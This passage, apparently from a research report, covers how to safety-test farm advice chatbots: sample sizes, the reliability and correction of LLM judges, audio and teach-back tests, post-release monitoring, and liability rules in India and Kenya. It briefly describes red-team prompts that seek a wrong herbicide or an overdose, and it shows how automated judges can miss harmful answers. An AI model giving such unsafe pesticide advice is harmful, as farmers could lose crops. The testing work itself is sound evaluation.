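| Four dimensions (Minkoff and colleagues) | Accuracy, local relevance, trust, safety | It reviews benchmarks and does not test a service |
| Exclusion rules (Digital Green) | Banned pesticides, missing safety steps, gender-insensitive content | Live replies |

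Digital Green also uses red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad answers. CGAP's *Beyond the Chat* describes this only as a test for gender bias, but it would also suit pesticide advice. A tester could ask for a herbicide for sesame, or for a stronger dose because the last one failed. The fine-tuning protocol from Li and colleagues (not the Pezego team) forbids recommending unclear mixtures of pesticides. Red teamers could test that rule by asking whether four products can be mixed in one tank, as happened in Chuzhou.

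### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that a share *p* of a service's answers would do serious harm if farmers followed them. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no harmful answers:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate above which a test of that size would have less than a 5% chance of finding none.

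The next table applies the formula to tests of different sizes. The tests named in it are examples of size only, because several of them did find errors. Ten million queries is a realistic total for a national service, since Bharat-VISTAAR logged 7.2 million in about five months.

| Questions, with no harmful answers | Test of that size | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
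| 114 | AIEP's questions with expert reference answers | 2.6% | 260,000 |
| 200 | Digital Green's pesticide questions | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 416 | AI AgriBench | 0.7% | 72,000 |
| 1,240 | Pezego's simulated reports | 0.24% | 24,000 |
| 3,000 | – | 0.1% | 10,000 |

An operator who finds one harmful answer needs a larger test, of about 4,700 questions, to show that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000, and one who finds two needs about 6,300.

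The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what farmers ask. Rewording a question adds little evidence. KrishokChat's 11,224 treatment questions would give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate if they were all independent, but they come from 1,440 underlying items. If the variants of each item succeed or fail together, the bound is 0.2%, nearly eight times as high.

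Each language needs its own test, because the same software can fail in different ways. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that the speech recogniser from Sarvam AI, an Indian company, got 35.8% of words wrong in Odia. Its error rate rose to 43.3% when they gave farming words more weight. In Telugu, the same weighting lowered it from 46.5% to 32.5%. At about 3,000 questions per language, a service in six languages, such as FarmerChat, would need about 18,000.

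An operator can test fewer questions by concentrating on dangerous subjects. Suppose one question in ten is about pesticides and the other nine carry no serious risk. A rate of dangerous answers below 1 in 100 on pesticide questions then means a rate below 1 in 1,000 overall, and showing this takes only 300 pesticide questions. But farmers who ask about pesticides could face a risk of up to 1 in 100. Showing that their risk is also below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 pesticide questions.

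If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, checking 3,000 answers takes 500 hours, or about 62 eight-hour days. Checking that many in each of six languages would take one person well over a year. A national service can afford this, but a small charity that changes its model every few months can't, which is why LLM judges are appealing.

### Whether AI judges are reliable enough

The AIEP team compared an LLM judge's marks with agronomists' marks for the same answers. Collis and colleagues found that the judge's marks were similar on average, though sometimes slightly lower. The correlation, which shows whether the two gave high and low marks to the same answers, was only low to medium. Other automatic measures, such as word overlap, did worse.

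The correlation may be weak partly because the agronomists scored nearly every answer well, which left little variation for the judge to match. Collis and colleagues consider the judge a good substitute for experts in a broad assessment. That seems reasonable for measuring average quality, but a safety test has to find the few dangerous answers, and two graders can agree on the average while disagreeing about which answers are bad.

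Pezego's judge, GPT-5.5-pro, had a more relevant test. Li and colleagues compared its decisions with those of the Ghanaian extension officers on the 135 workshop reports. Their counts produce this table:

| | Judge flagged the draft | Judge passed the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers changed the advice | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Officers accepted the advice | 2 | 114 | 116 |
| Total | 18 | 117 | 135 |

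The judge agreed with the officers on 130 of the 135 reports, or 96.3%. Li and colleagues report 91.9%, which does not match their counts.

Simple agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that passed every draft would agree with the officers 85.9% of the time while catching no problems. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

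In this case, the officers changed 19 of 135 drafts and the judge flagged 18. If the two sets of decisions were unrelated, both would pick the same draft for change 1.9% of the time and both would pass it 74.5% of the time, for a total of 76.3% after rounding. Kappa is then:

(96.3 − 76.3) ÷ (100 − 76.3) = 0.84.

The published value is 0.77. Both published figures would fit if the calculation counted all 33 officer-edited drafts as needing change, including the 14 whose advice stayed the same, and the judge made 11 mistakes, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. The counts suggest that the judge did better than Li and colleagues claim.

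The evidence for the judge is still thin because it rests on 19 drafts that needed changes. The judge caught 16 of them, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 97%. Most of the officers' changes added missing details, so the result is weak evidence of whether the judge would notice a tenfold overdose. If the officers and the judge both missed a dangerous dose, that appears as agreement in the table.

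#### Correcting a judge's score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to adjust a judge's score for its known mistakes. An evaluator needs two figures from a set of answers that experts have also marked: the share of sound answers that the judge passes (*a*) and the share of faulty answers that it flags (*b*). The corrected share of sound answers is:

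(share the judge passed + *b* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1).

For Pezego, *a* is 114 ÷ 116, or 0.983, and *b* is 16 ÷ 19, or 0.842. The judge passed 94% of the full system's answers to the simulated reports. The corrected share is (0.94 + 0.842 − 1) ÷ (0.983 + 0.842 − 1), or about 95%, so the correction raises the share by only about one percentage point.

The uncertainty is much larger than the correction. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 91% to 99%, so between roughly 10 and 110 of the 1,240 answers may have broken a rule, compared with 74 based on the raw score. Adding simulated reports would narrow this range only slightly. It would help most to have experts mark more reports, particularly sound ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-alarm rate.

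*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that such corrections become unstable when experts have marked only a few answers. It also warns that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so an operator that replaces its language model should have experts mark some of the new model's answers before relying on the old correction.

#### Using a judge as a filter

Correction does not help much when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 3 of 3,000 answers are harmful and the judge has the same error rates as Pezego's. It would flag two or three of the harmful answers and about 52 sound ones, giving a raw harm rate of 1.8%, or 18 times the true rate of 0.1%.

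If the same judge filtered the answers first, experts could check the 54 or so it flagged in about nine hours, instead of all 3,000 in 500 hours. Because the judge would miss some harmful answers, the operator would need about 3,600 questions to get the same upper bound of 1 in 1,000, or 5,000 if the judge caught only 60% of the harmful answers. Extra questions add little work when software does most of the grading. Experts should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, in case the judge keeps missing one kind of error.

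### Tests suited to smallholders

Most published evaluations start with a typed question and end with a written answer. Farmers on basic phones need tests that start and end with sound. Operators and researchers have tried parts of what is needed:

| Test | Tried so far? |
|---|---|
| Farmers' recordings, from spoken question to spoken answer | Partly: large tests of transcription, a small pilot on the resulting advice |
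| Errors weighted by severity | Partly: for words in transcripts and for large dose errors |
| Products checked against a current register | Partly: in Pezego, with simulated reports |
| Listeners repeating the advice in their own words | No known published test of a farm chatbot |
| The same safety test after every model update | No known published results from an operator |
| Counts of harm after release | No known published counts |

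**Recorded speech** is the easiest place to start. Chandrashekar and colleagues have released 10,864 FarmerChat recordings with transcripts in Hindi, Telugu and Odia. An operator can play them into its service and have an agronomist who speaks the language compare the spoken reply with the original question. This would catch the mushroom error whichever step caused it, without the agronomist having to inspect each one. New models may have trained on public recordings, so the operator should also keep some of its own recordings unpublished for testing.

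**Weighting errors by severity** keeps many minor mistakes from hiding a few disastrous ones. Suppose two services each give 1,000 answers. Service A makes 60 errors, of which 58 cost the farmer $10 each and two cost $2,000 each. Service B makes 100 errors that cost $10 each. A makes fewer errors, but they cost farmers $4,580 in total, compared with $1,000 for B.

A safety test should give the highest weight to doses, units, product names and the word "not". Chandrashekar and colleagues did not design their word weights for safety testing. They give a quantity half the weight of a crop or pest name, and they treat any word missing from their list as an ordinary word. In a pesticide question, a wrong quantity could easily do more damage than a wrong crop name. Their Hindi results also include 11 cases in which the unit *ekad* (acre) became *ek* (one).

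Testers need **a current pesticide register** because approvals change. They could choose products that have recently lost their approval and ask the service how to control the pests those products were used against. If the service still recommends the products, its library or its model is out of date. Testers should record the date of the register, since a service that passes may fail once approvals change again.

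**Asking listeners to repeat the advice** is a technique that doctors call teach-back. A tester would play an answer once over an ordinary phone line, then ask the listener what she would buy, how much she would put in each tank and how long she would wait before picking. The listener could also measure coloured water into a sprayer, which would show whether she had confused the amount per tank with the amount for the whole field.

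This test can uncover common misunderstandings without thousands of people. If 60 listeners all get the dose right, the upper bound on the share who would get it wrong is 5%. The group should include many people with little schooling, few of whom were in the Kenyan FarmerChat survey.

**Retesting after updates** requires questions the developers haven't seen. The Center for Digital Agriculture does not publish AI AgriBench's questions, so that developers can't tune their models to them. But an organisation that wants a score requests the questions, runs its own model and sends in the answers. It then has the questions, and the AgriBench consortium has to trust that the answers came unedited from the service farmers use. Independent testers could avoid both problems by ringing the service's public number as ordinary callers.

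### Finding harm after release

Even a good test before release will miss problems that appear only in a particular season or district. An operator could phone a random sample of farmers two or three weeks after they received pesticide advice and ask what they sprayed and how the crop looks. Finding no serious damage among 3,000 farmers would put the upper bound on the rate of such damage at 1 in 1,000. At the Kenyan survey's 19% response rate, reaching 3,000 farmers would mean calling almost 16,000, and those who had lost a crop might be more or less willing to talk than the others.

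A cheaper method is to search the service's own logs for complaints. The Chuzhou farmer asked the chatbot about his dead sesame, but there is no report that his question alerted anyone at the company. Software could find conversations in which a farmer uses words such as "burned", "wilted" or "dying" in the weeks after a pesticide recommendation, and pass them to an agronomist. This would also find slow damage that a farmer had not connected with the advice.

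If the agronomist confirms a mistake, the operator can search for everyone who received the same advice and warn those who haven't sprayed yet. Doing this quickly requires records of the original audio, transcript, translation, retrieved passages, model version and final reply. Without these records, staff may not know which step caused the error or who else it affected.

Operators could share confirmed cases of wrong advice, without farmers' names. If one service recommends the wrong herbicide for sesame, the other operators can test their own services with the same question. A shared list would grow slowly if operators feared lawsuits or the loss of grants, so funders may need to make reporting a condition of their support.

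### Rules and liability in India and Kenya

Neither India nor Kenya has a known law specifically on AI advice to farmers. India regulates pesticides mainly under the Insecticides Act of 1968. The government has drafted a replacement, the Pesticides Management Bill, 2025, and invited comments until 4 February 2026 (PIB, 2026). In September, the agriculture minister said consultations were still under way (Webindia123, *Clear need for new legislation concerning seeds, pesticides*, 2026).

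The debate over the bill has mostly concerned products and sellers. Business Standard's *Pesticide industry seeks tighter rules for online sales and traceability* (2026) reports that the industry body CropLife India wants digital platforms to follow the same rules as conventional markets. Such rules might apply to a chatbot that also sells pesticides, but probably not to one that only recommends them. South First's *Pesticide Management Bill 2025 falls short of addressing risks to farmers* criticizes the draft for not making manufacturers liable for poisoning. A farmer harmed by bad advice could therefore struggle to get compensation from the chatbot's operator or the pesticide's maker.

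General consumer law may not help a farmer much if she loses her crop after following a chatbot's advice. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services, and most farm chatbots are free. She could still sue for negligence, but she would have to prove what the service told her and that this advice, rather than the weather or the seed, killed the crop.

Kenya is considering broader rules. It has no dedicated AI law in force, but an AI bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026 (Chambers, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026). In June, EY (2026) still described the bill as a proposal. According to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, the bill would classify AI used in agriculture as high-risk and require operators of high-risk systems to carry out risk assessments with human oversight.

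Under Kenya's proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill, a new commissioner would audit AI systems and monitor them after release (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026*, 2026). Chambers reports that anyone who deploys a high-risk system without the required risk assessment could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or two years in prison.

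These powers could make post-release monitoring routine for farm chatbots, but a fine does not compensate a farmer for a lost harvest. Analysts quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* list liability among the bill's gaps. Responsibility is hard to assign because one answer may involve a model company, an operator, a translation provider, a ministry's manual and a support agent. In China, Doubao's terms of service make the user responsible. Minkoff and colleagues count the lack of consumer protection and liability among the main risks of these tools.

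Regulators could help farmers without deciding every question of fault. They could require operators to keep each pesticide answer for at least a full season, give the farmer a copy on request and report confirmed crop losses. A farmer who calls from a basic phone would then have the same evidence as one who uses an app.

### The cost of delay

Heavy testing can also harm farmers by keeping useful advice from them. Collis and colleagues urge developers to deploy early because real use reveals problems that development may miss. *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, an opinion article in Kenya's *The Standard*, warns that compliance costs can cripple small companies. It classes agricultural tools as low-risk and argues for lighter rules for start-ups that build them.

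IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) reports Dr Pradhan's view that many digital farming projects never get beyond the pilot stage because their backers expand them before evaluating them rigorously. Precision Development recommends quick checks with users first, but considers a randomised trial or similar evaluation essential before a service operates at scale. FarmerChat passed a million users before any of its randomised trials had produced results, and its Ethiopian trial runs until 2028. Waiting for such trials would delay services by years, while a test with 3,000 questions could take weeks.

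How much delay is worthwhile depends on the subject. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that right advice gains a farmer $60 and wrong advice loses her $200. If a service is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions and 70% of the time on pesticides, she gains an average of $47 per ordinary answer and loses an average of $18 per pesticide answer. If the service receives 1,000 questions a day, of which 100 are about pesticides, each day of delay costs farmers $42,300 in gains from ordinary advice and saves them $1,800 in losses from pesticide advice.

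The objection to delay is therefore strong for most farming questions but weak for pesticides. The figures are invented and assume farmers would gain nothing without the service, but the conclusion holds if ordinary advice helps on average and pesticide advice hurts. The Standard's description of farm tools as low-risk fits a chatbot that gives market prices much better than one that recommends insecticides.

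An operator can open the service for ordinary questions after a short test, while experts approve every pesticide answer before it goes out. If the model stays the same, the experts' decisions on its unedited drafts can count towards the 3,000 reviewed pesticide answers the operator needs. This would be slow for a small service. Ulangizi received about 44 questions a day in its pilot. If one in ten concerned pesticides, collecting 3,000 would take almost two years. To finish within a season, the operator would have to add recorded questions from other services.
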